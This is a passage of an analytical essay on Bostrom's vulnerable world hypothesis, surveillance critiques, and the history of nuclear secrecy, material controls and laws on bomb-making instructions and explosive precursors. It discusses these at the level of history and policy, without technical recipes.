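Even very accurate software would mostly flag innocent people, because attackers are so rare. If it flagged all eight of the year's attackers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, there would be 8 million innocent suspects, or a million for each attacker.

Bostrom expects that, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With eight plotters a year, that would allow 800 mistakes among 8 billion people, or one for every ten million people. The software in the example makes ten thousand times as many mistakes.

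A false alarm does not have to end in prison, however, because in Bostrom's scheme an officer checks it first. Most alarms would end with a question or with no action. If each check took ten minutes, about 800 full-time officers could deal with 8 million alarms in a year. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of people every day instead of every year, there would be 8 million alarms a day. Checking them would require roughly 170,000 officers on duty each day, which a trillion-dollar scheme could still afford.

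The accuracy of these checks is a bigger worry than their cost. An officer who has seen only false alarms for an entire career will expect the next one to be false too. Yet to stop 99.9% of attacks, the software and the officers together can miss only one attacker in a thousand. Making the software less sensitive would flag fewer innocent people but let more attackers through.

Bostrom mentions two milder versions. A state could bar people it suspects on weak evidence from getting the necessary equipment instead of jailing them, or it could make only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. A ban would harm wrongly suspected people far less than jail would, but it only works if the equipment is scarce. Tagging only some people requires the state to identify nearly every future attacker, and some of the undeterrable few will have given nobody a reason to suspect them.

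### Tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges that he writes "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of his proposal for surveillance and world governance, because they are already well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He does list some. A despot could use the system to crush a rebellion, and a majority could use it to force its way of life on everyone. People who knew that everything was on record might stop saying anything unusual. If a bad ideology captured a world government, no rival country would be left to show that another way was better.

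Leaving the system switched off does not remove these dangers. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes a warning from Sanchez (2013) about compulsory home cameras that the police could activate only with a warrant. Governments might respect the rules for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would be ready for the first government that wanted to abuse them.

Bostrom offers two replies. First, designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone saw the data, and could show each official only what the task required. Second, a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in panic after an attack. The second reply seems weak, since a panicking government could also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards. Surveillance might also cause the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Bostrom counts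 the permanent blighting of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, and a world tyranny that could detect every plot against it might fit that description.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but is very reluctant to accept surveillance as the remedy, which he summarises as "you now live under Big Brother". Still, he asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. Apple, he notes, knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen, yet seems to have done him little harm. He thinks surveillance systems could be much improved, because most have had little outside oversight and no competition. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means very strong guarantees rather than mathematical proof, and leaves the design to future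 work. The comparison with Apple is only partly reassuring, because a company cannot arrest its customers, whereas Bostrom's freedom officers could have people arrested.

Surveillance might also create the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of it. The title refers to an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, growing surveillance could produce more attackers, who would seem to justify more surveillance. He recommends deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarian movements instead.

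Ćirković's main evidence is a novel, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the Panopticon raised the share of attempts that the police stop from 99% to 99.9%, a tenfold increase in the number of people who wanted to attack would cancel the gain. Bostrom could reply that such an increase is unlikely, and that even a smaller number of would-be attackers would need policing. Ćirković accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary if the world turned out to be unlucky enough.

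### Would anyone recognise a black ball?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards easy nukes. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he says he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computers. He quotes Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who in 2018 plotted an index of weapons' lethality. The index rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

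This is good evidence against vulnerability increasing steadily, but weaker evidence against the sudden discovery Bostrom describes, because a chart of explosives drawn in 1930 would not have predicted the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Nielsen recounts that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

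But if, as that reply implies, no trend can count against the hypothesis, it is hard to see what could. Nielsen concedes that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a *Friendly World Hypothesis*, on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic, and complains that many scientists assume this without arguing for it. He also notes that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, so whether a discovery is a black ball may depend on existing defences.

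Hanson also applies the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" to making policy under such uncertainty. He points out that one can invent extreme scenarios against strong government as easily as for it, and thinks Bostrom should have looked as hard for new disadvantages of stronger governance as he did for new advantages. This seems fair. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to want more surveillance, but how strong a reason depends on a probability that nobody knows.

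Ćirković would rather identify the black balls before anyone draws them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show which lines of research lead to danger. He compares the task to a car breakdown, where the owner does not despair at the thousands of parts but finds a mechanic who knows how they fit together. The analogy makes forecasting look easier than it is, since mechanics learn on cars that already exist. A good map would also be an information hazard, because it would show attackers where to look. Bostrom notes that research into risks can increase them in this way.

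Bostrom's more modest version of the same idea, *differential technological development*, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It requires only a rough judgment about which technologies to favor, such as preferring better disease monitoring to cheaper uranium enrichment. Bostrom considers it worthwhile but insufficient against lasting dangers. Nielsen adds that markets tend to supply too little protection because its benefits go to everyone.

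### Collapse without an attacker

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that a civilisation could collapse without drawing a black ball. He suggests that ordinary, useful technologies make societies more efficient and more interdependent until one failure brings down many systems. If a system needs all of its parts, and each part *i* fails independently with probability F*ᵢ*, the whole fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − F*ᵢ*). For a hundred parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, this is about 63%.

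Companies often don't know what they depend on. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, car makers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut down. Each company has a reason to protect itself, but not to pay for the stability of everyone else, so Manheim expects too little investment in spare capacity and backups. His claim that this will eventually cause a complete collapse depends on several assumptions, and he accepts that one of them could be false. Computer networks, for example, have become very robust because engineers designed them to be.

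Preventive policing does not reduce this kind of risk, because there is nobody to catch. Manheim agrees with Bostrom that global governance and some restraint on technology could help, but he wants much more investment in resilience. Bostrom could answer that resilience would not save a city from a nuclear bomb, but it could still help with many lesser attacks, because a society with spare food, medicine and electricity can survive an attack that would destroy a more fragile one. In Bostrom's terms, resilience raises the number of successful attacks needed for devastation, and it does this even if nobody knows who the attackers are.

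## Nuclear weapon designs and the control of bomb material

A real nuclear bomb, unlike the one in Bostrom's story, needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes an industrial plant. A government that wants to stop others from building a bomb can guard the knowledge, the material or both. The United States has guarded both since the 1940s, so we cannot tell from the small number of nuclear powers which mattered more. Better evidence comes from cases where secrecy failed but the material stayed scarce.

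### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard had worried about the military use of a chain reaction since 1933. In January 1939 he learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom, and he suspected that each split might release neutrons that could split more atoms. He asked Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning him that a cable proposing secrecy might follow. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and it published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

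Szilard kept trying. Fermi thought publication was a matter of scientific morality, but he gave way to a majority, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. At the end of March another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris to propose that scientists send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to help, and Niels Bohr did too, despite his doubts.

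Joliot refused, and his refusal alone defeated the scheme. He believed in open, international science, and his group did not expect everyone to keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate that each split releases three or four neutrons, which was too high but convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

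Self-censorship worked better in 1940, with Europe at war. Szilard, Fermi and others withheld important papers. After two Berkeley physicists published a revealing one in June, protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, without a government order. In the official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth called the arrangement very successful and stressed that it was voluntary.

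The table combines Weart's history with that of Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

| Result | What the discoverers did | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons per split | Joliot's group published it in April 1939 | Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments |
| Conditions for a working reactor | Szilard withheld his calculations in February 1940 | Werner Heisenberg reached similar conclusions in Germany |
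| How many neutrons carbon absorbs | Fermi withheld his measurement in 1940 | German physicists made their own in 1941 |
| Reactors as a source of plutonium | Louis Turner of Princeton withheld his paper in May 1940 | German scientists had the idea in July 1940; Soviet scientists got it from spies in 1943 |
| Neptunium, which decays into plutonium | The Berkeley physicists published it in June 1940 | Soviet scientists seem to have missed the article until 1943 |

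Competent rivals could evidently work out much of what the Americans withheld, and they sometimes overlooked what the Americans published.

Historians disagree about how much the secrecy hindered Germany. Many wartime reactor designs used graphite, a form of carbon, to slow neutrons, which works only if the carbon absorbs very few of them. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart, writing in 1976, thought that publishing Fermi's measurement of neutron absorption in carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

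Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account. Heisenberg had already predicted the same value for carbon that Fermi measured. Walther Bothe's 1941 measurement was much higher, largely because his graphite contained impurities, but a colleague identified them within months. The German army still gave up on graphite in 1942, because it saw no practical way to make it purer and the country was short of coke, the raw material. American graphite was barely good enough until physicists found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania. If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's number would have been of little use to the Germans, though it might have persuaded them to look harder for better graphite.

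*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Katja Grace's study for MIRI of Szilard's secrecy campaign. She concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This seems a fair assessment of secrecy about particular results. Joliot's article did more harm than any of the later leaks, because several governments learned from it that the subject was worth funding.

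Secrecy could also reveal information. Ord relates that Soviet scientists realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. After Hiroshima, the US government published Smyth's report to define what scientists could discuss. The first printing included a sentence about a reactor problem that the government had meant to keep secret, and the second left it out. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

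### Secret from the moment it exists

The scientists who set up these controls expected them to be temporary. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says that even the military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book on the subject, Wilson (2021) notes that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted to control nuclear materials more than documents. But while Congress was drafting a law in early 1946, General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein thinks that without this leak the law might never have included a new category of secret, Restricted Data.

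Restricted Data covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb material, and its use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. It is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, whereas most official secrets start out public until an official decides to classify them. CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that lawyers therefore call Restricted Data "born secret". Even a physicist who worked out a weapon design alone would be holding a government secret.

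The government has seldom used this power against private research. Secrecy News reported that the government had done so only for SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, then issued a correction after an official remembered at least one other case. That case also involved laser separation, so in both cases the government was protecting a way of making bomb material rather than a bomb design.

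### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials wondered how easily an unspecified "Nth country" could follow. In 1964 the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California tried to find out by asking two new physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only published literature. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, has collected the surviving documents.

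The bomb had to be powerful enough that a few like it would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations". The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid all classified information. They still needed security clearances, because the law made their own ideas secret. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that they couldn't tell from anyone's facial expression whether they were on the right track.

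The team chose the harder of the two bomb types the United States used in 1945, partly because it was more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The team completed a first design by the end of 1965 and the final version in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They judged it credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's.

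Frank did not think the experiment showed that anyone with access to a library could design a bomb, though journalists have often cited it as proof of this. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he replied that Livermore selected its staff strictly and that these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. They also had an advantage over the wartime scientists because they knew from the start that a bomb would work.

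Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the design would have worked as its designers expected. Censors removed most of the technical evaluation before its release, but the remaining fragments show that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with some of the team's numbers and that the reviewers thought confidence in the predicted explosion was unwarranted. Frank's encouraging remark became public decades later, from Dobson's memory. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have been much weaker than the one at Hiroshima, if it had exploded at all. His doubts are less reassuring about terrorism than about war between states because, as he points out, a far smaller explosion in the right place would satisfy a terrorist.

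The team built nothing. A separate cost estimate in the report put the reactor and processing plants needed to make the plutonium at about $60 million, or roughly $600 million in today's money. Running them would take several hundred people and another $10 million a year. The design had cost only the salaries of three young physicists, so almost all the cost of a bomb was in the material.

### *The Progressive* and the value of lost time

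Twelve years later the government went to court over a more advanced design. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, had figured out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopaedia articles. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to publish his account in May 1979 to show that official secrecy was futile. Its editors sent the Department of Energy a copy to check for accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data, offered to help rewrite those parts, and sued when the magazine declined.

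Morland and the editors argued that everything in the article was already public. The government disputed this, and also argued that public facts can become secret once somebody selects and combines them. In his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) largely accepted the government's case. He could not find some of the article's ideas in print. Even where the facts were public, he wrote, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones and ask the right questions.

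Because a hydrogen bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry, Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. But he worried that it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it around "blind alleys". As an example, he described how French physicists in the 1930s overlooked a seemingly elementary point about chain reactions, and nobody noticed the oversight for about a year. More than a quarter of a century after the first American test, only five countries had a hydrogen bomb. A delay might be worthwhile even if others would eventually succeed.

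He then compared the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the error. Allowing publication by mistake could result in nuclear war. He offered mediation first, then issued a preliminary injunction.

Like Bostrom's case for surveillance, this reasoning depends on a probability that nobody knew. Warren never estimated how much the article would raise the chance of war.

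The injunction soon became useless. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. A newspaper then published a letter from Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also disclosed the secret. The government gave up, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. The case had delayed publication by six months, but it had also given people around the world reason to think the article was worth studying.

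There was no rush to build hydrogen bombs after Morland's article. North Korea tested what it said was a hydrogen bomb in 2017, but by then it had its own source of plutonium and had carried out five other nuclear tests. The article may still have saved some government a few months of work, but people outside that government would probably not know.

### Why terrorists have not built a bomb

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever built a nuclear weapon, but at least one has shown interest. A former member of al-Qaeda told a New York court in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the 1990s for $1.5 million, though there is no sign that it ever obtained anything it could use.

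The main reason is probably the material. Ord's breakdown of American wartime spending shows how much more went into making it than into designing the bombs. The programme cost $1.83 billion, of which 60% went to the uranium plants and other works at Oak Ridge, 20% to the plutonium plant at Hanford, and 4% to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. Ord cautions that spending understates the difficulty of the science, because first-rate physicists were scarce. A terrorist group might still recruit a physicist, but it could hardly hide a plant that employed thousands of people.

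Stealing the material would be easier than making it, so governments guard it and count it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does much of the counting. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check it. Inspectors measure stocks, compare them with the records, and install seals and cameras to reveal any tampering between visits. These *safeguards* detect a government that diverts its own material. They don't physically stop a thief, and they don't cover most of the nuclear powers' military stocks, which those countries guard themselves. Police have seized smuggled bomb-grade material several times since the early 1990s, but never enough for a bomb.

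A group that had the material would still need tacit knowledge. Frank told audiences that many people after the war had believed the secret of the bomb could fit on a few pieces of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but real understanding was much harder to transfer. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this point in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), arguing that designers rely on judgement acquired through years of practice and criticism from senior colleagues. Most countries that followed the United States took longer to build a bomb than the wartime project had, although they knew it was possible and some had American plans or experience. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but its first test came more than five years after its 1947 decision to build a bomb.

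MacKenzie and Spinardi inferred that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for a generation, the skill might partly be lost and later builders would have to reinvent it. The Nth Country Experiment, in which three physicists with no weapons experience designed a bomb, is some evidence against this. But nobody tried to build their bomb, and much of the tacit knowledge is about how to build one.

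Terrorists also cannot count on a government to give them a bomb, because a ruler who handed one over would lose control of it and still risk retaliation. Unlike a terrorist cell, a government has territory, cities and leaders that its enemies can easily find and attack. The victim can usually see where a missile came from, and if terrorists smuggle the bomb in, scientists may be able to trace its material to the source.

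The threat of retaliation has probably helped to prevent nuclear war between governments since 1945. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, only a few people in each could order an attack, and rivals watch them constantly. Deterrence ought to work best under these conditions, yet it has nearly failed by accident. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Deterrence also does little to stop countries from acquiring the bomb, since a government that fears attack has more reason to want one.

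### The Khan network

Controls on bomb material depend on few people knowing how to make it, but that knowledge can spread easily. In the early 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm that was helping to develop centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and his centrifuges later produced uranium for Pakistan's bombs.

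From the late 1980s, he and a network of engineers and traders in Europe, Asia and Africa sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They bought parts from many companies, some of which did not know what the parts were for, and had other parts made in a factory in Malaysia. Libya also received plans for a weapon. The network collapsed after October 2003, when American and European officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

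Nearly every kind of control failed for years. The Dutch firm failed to keep its designs secret, and export rules did not stop traders who ordered parts separately. Khan was almost impossible to deter, even though his whereabouts were known, because Pakistan's government protected him. A Dutch court sentenced him to four years in prison in his absence, but an appeals court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. When he confessed on television in 2004, Pakistan's president pardoned him. He spent some years under house arrest and died in 2021, a national hero to many Pakistanis.

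His customers' results varied widely. Libya had money, parts and a weapon design, but no working enrichment plant when it abandoned its programme in December 2003. Iran obtained its first centrifuge designs in 1987 but did not announce until 2006 that it had enriched uranium for reactor fuel. A lack of tacit knowledge and the difficulty of buying good parts in secret seem to have held both countries back. But Iran also trained a generation of engineers during those nineteen years.

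### Iran after the air strikes

Israel and the United States have since tried to undo that achievement by force. In June 2025 they bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war, and Israel killed several of the country's leading nuclear scientists. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

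EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, and that the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. Some of the uranium was close to weapons grade. Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites. According to Murphy, the agency's director told its board on 19 November 2026 that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

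There may also be a fourth enrichment plant. Iran told the agency about one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency said that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

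The strikes destroyed equipment that had taken years to build. They cannot have destroyed all the knowledge, because many engineers must have learned to build and run centrifuges over two decades, and most of that knowledge would survive the killing of a few leaders. The strikes also ended the inspections that told outsiders where the uranium was. If Iran has lost its machines and its stockpile is buried under rubble, the strikes may have set it back several years. If it has kept the uranium and some hidden centrifuges, it could need much less time than it did before 2006. Nobody outside Iran can yet say which is closer to the truth.

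### Did secrecy buy time?

Whether secrecy helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons depends on the kind of secret and on who wants to know it. One view of this history is that secrecy was pointless because the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium was enough to limit that spread. Another is that secrecy gave the world years that it could use.

Suppose that a country needs M years to produce its bomb material and D years to design a weapon, and works on both at once. It has a bomb after T years, where

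T = max(M, D)

If a country works on the material and the design at the same time, and the material takes six years and the design three, it will have a bomb in six years. Secrecy that doubles the design time to six years would not delay the bomb, and secrecy that triples it to nine would delay it by three years. For countries that have not yet built plants to produce the material, the Livermore experiment suggests that design secrets rarely determine when they get a bomb.

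The Soviet bomb fits this pattern. Spies had given Moscow detailed American plans by 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. Ord cites Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, as saying that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. At that stage, he needed uranium ore more than he needed further designs. Ord also thinks that one of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could work, which the United States revealed at Hiroshima.

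If a group stole finished material, however, M would be close to zero, and every year that secrecy added to D would delay the bomb by a year. The same would be true of a government that already had a stockpile for other reasons. Secrecy about designs therefore protects best against the people whom material controls have failed to stop. This is a good reason to keep designs secret, even though secrecy probably did little to slow the Soviet Union.

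Secrecy about production is more valuable, because it raises M. Engineers gave up on centrifuges during the war, but small teams later made them work with fairly minor changes, and Ord estimates that they are about 50 times as efficient as other ways of separating uranium. Bomb material is therefore scarce partly because enrichment is hard to learn. Khan took that knowledge from the Netherlands and sold it, which weakened the barrier that people have in mind when they call secrecy pointless, the scarcity of bomb material.

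Secrecy and scarce material do not fully explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Japan and Germany could almost certainly build a bomb within a few years if they chose to, but they have so far preferred American protection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The delays caused by secrecy and scarce material gave governments time to make such arrangements, which might have been much harder to negotiate if a dozen more countries had already had the bomb.

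## Home-made explosives and the watch on ingredients

Governments can guard the large plants that produce material for nuclear bombs, but people can make ordinary explosives at home from chemicals with everyday uses. Publishers have sold instructions for generations, so neither secrecy nor scarcity does much to prevent bombings. Governments depend mostly on noticing who buys the ingredients and who talks about using them.

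### Instructions in the library

In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Within hours, somebody had posted directions on the internet for building a similar bomb. The Senate voted to outlaw some teaching of bomb-making, but Congress as a whole first asked the government to find out how easily people could get such instructions and whether attackers used them.

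The US Department of Justice (1997) reported that a quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications devoted largely to making bombs and similar weapons. One member of the study's committee found more than 110 such texts on a single website, all free to read and print. Underground publishers had produced some of this material, but a bomber could learn as much from manuals written for soldiers, farmers and road engineers, so a ban on everything useful to bombers would have had to include those manuals.

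It was harder to establish whether the instructions had caused any bombings. Police often found manuals in bombers' homes, and in at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and mid-1996, investigators recovered texts that suspects had taken from the internet. This evidence is mostly circumstantial, because a bomber who owned a manual may have learned to build the bomb some other way. The link was clearer in a few cases, such as that of a Kansas suspect who admitted copying a device from a magazine article about a murder investigation, and that of three people in Oklahoma who were working from a manual when the FBI arrested them.

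Recorded bombing incidents in the United States almost quadrupled between 1984 and 1994. The department admitted that it had "no empirical data" on how much of the increase, if any, came from easier access to instructions. The internet can't have caused much of the increase, because few Americans were online for most of that decade.

Some of the instructions were also bad. In 1996 two boys aged 11 and 14 burned themselves severely with a mixture they had read about online, and a member of an internet discussion group complained that a posted recipe had nearly blown his arms off. Such instructions may lead more people to try without making them much more likely to succeed.

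According to the study, the department also knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. Around half included sketches or phrases from public sources, but as far as the department knew, nobody had ever built a working nuclear device from published information. Published information was available on both nuclear and ordinary bombs, but would-be bombers could get the ingredients only for ordinary ones.

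### A law against teaching would-be bombers

The US Constitution's protection of free speech ruled out a general ban on bomb-making instructions. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, the government may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to provoke immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed. A manual that a stranger may read years later hardly meets that test. The government also cannot normally punish people for publishing true information they obtained lawfully.

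Courts treat instruction differently when it is part of a particular crime. A man who coaches a robber is helping with the robbery, even if he only talks. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes how Congress based a law on this distinction. Senator Dianne Feinstein's first version, in 1995, would have punished people who taught bomb-making knowing that someone would probably use the lesson for a crime. Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that explosives manufacturers teach people to make explosives for legitimate reasons. The Senate approved the proposal in three successive years, but negotiators with the House removed it each time. Congress passed it in 1999 as part of a bill for the relief of a single company, with narrower wording that largely followed the Justice Department's advice.

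The US federal statute 18 U.S.C. 842(p) created two offences, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison. The first is to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, intending someone to use it for a federal crime of violence. The second is to give such information to a particular person, knowing that the person intends to use it for such a crime. A librarian or publisher who only suspects that some reader is dangerous commits neither offence.

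Prosecutors seem to use the law rarely. TRAC, a research centre that compiles federal enforcement records, counted 12 prosecutions under all of section 842 in fiscal year 2026, up to June. That section also covers unlicensed dealing, theft and unsafe storage, so probably fewer than 12 were for teaching. However, the count may miss defendants whose main charge was something else.

In *U.S. v. Coronado*, prosecutors charged Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist, with the first offence because he had explained to an audience in San Diego in 2003 how he once made a fire bomb. The jury could not agree, and he later pleaded guilty. Christopher Arthur, who sold lessons in guerrilla tactics in North Carolina, committed the second offence when he taught an FBI informant who said he was expecting a visit from federal agents. Arthur was sentenced to 300 months in prison, including time for weapons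 charges. He appealed on the ground that the law forbids too much legitimate speech, but the appeals court upheld the law in December 2025, in an opinion by Judge Agee.

Arthur's case suggests that such cases are rare because prosecutors must prove what a teacher knew about a pupil's plans, which is much easier when the pupil is working for the FBI. The law is therefore most useful against people who teach in person or answer questions from strangers, while the books remain available.

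### Europe's controls on ingredients

According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019. The EU had restricted some ingredients since 2014, and a stricter law, Regulation 2019/1148, replaced those rules in February 2021.

The regulation has two lists of chemicals. Private individuals may not buy, possess or use those on the first list above a set strength, though shops can still sell weaker versions to the public. Anyone may buy those on the second list, but sellers must watch for suspicious purchases.

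A country can license exceptions for some of the restricted chemicals. Officials must consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether something safer would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether he has a criminal record. Most governments have decided against licensing. The Commission's list shows a ban in 16 member states and Norway, while eight member states issue licences, though Portugal does so for only one substance.

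Businesses and professionals can still buy what they need. The seller must ask for proof of identity, the buyer's trade and the intended use, and keep the answers for 18 months. If a request seems suspicious, for example because the buyer can't say what the chemical is for, the seller must report it to a national contact point within 24 hours, even if the sale did not go ahead. Online marketplaces have the same duty to report. Businesses must also report significant thefts and losses.

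Much of this resembles John Stuart Mill's proposal that sellers of poison record each buyer's name and purpose. He would probably have objected to the ban on private buyers, because it burdens everyone with an honest use for the stronger products.

However, the ban makes suspicious purchases easier to find. Suppose a million people in a country buy a certain chemical each year, and ten of them are planning a bombing. If sellers report half of the plotters and one in a thousand of the other buyers, the police receive five useful reports and about a thousand false ones. If a ban removes 95% of the honest buyers and sellers still report at the same rates, there will be only about 50 false reports. These numbers are invented, and some plotters would steal the chemical or choose another. Still, watching the buyers of a few products is a far smaller task than Bostrom's scheme for watching everyone,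 and it requires no cameras in people's homes.

Nobody has a good count of the plots that such reports have stopped, but some cases are well documented. In 2011 a chemical supplier in the United States told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas. Agents found that he had been collecting ingredients and listing targets, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. In 2015 staff at a hardware store near Frankfurt reported a couple who had bought an unusual amount of one chemical under a false name. Police found a pipe bomb in their cellar, and the authorities cancelled a cycle race that they feared was the target. The man went to prison for explosives offences, but the court did not find it proved that he had planned an attack. In both cases the authorities acted quickly on the report.

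In late 2010, Norwegian customs officers gave the security service a list of people who had bought chemicals from a Polish online shop. Anders Breivik's name was on it, but the service did not investigate him before July 2011, when he set off a bomb in Oslo and shot young people at a summer camp, killing 77 people. He had ordered very little from the shop, and he had registered a farm, which gave him a seemingly legitimate reason to buy the rest of what he needed. A commission of inquiry concluded that the service could have become aware of him before the attacks with better working methods, but it did not conclude that the service could certainly have stopped him.

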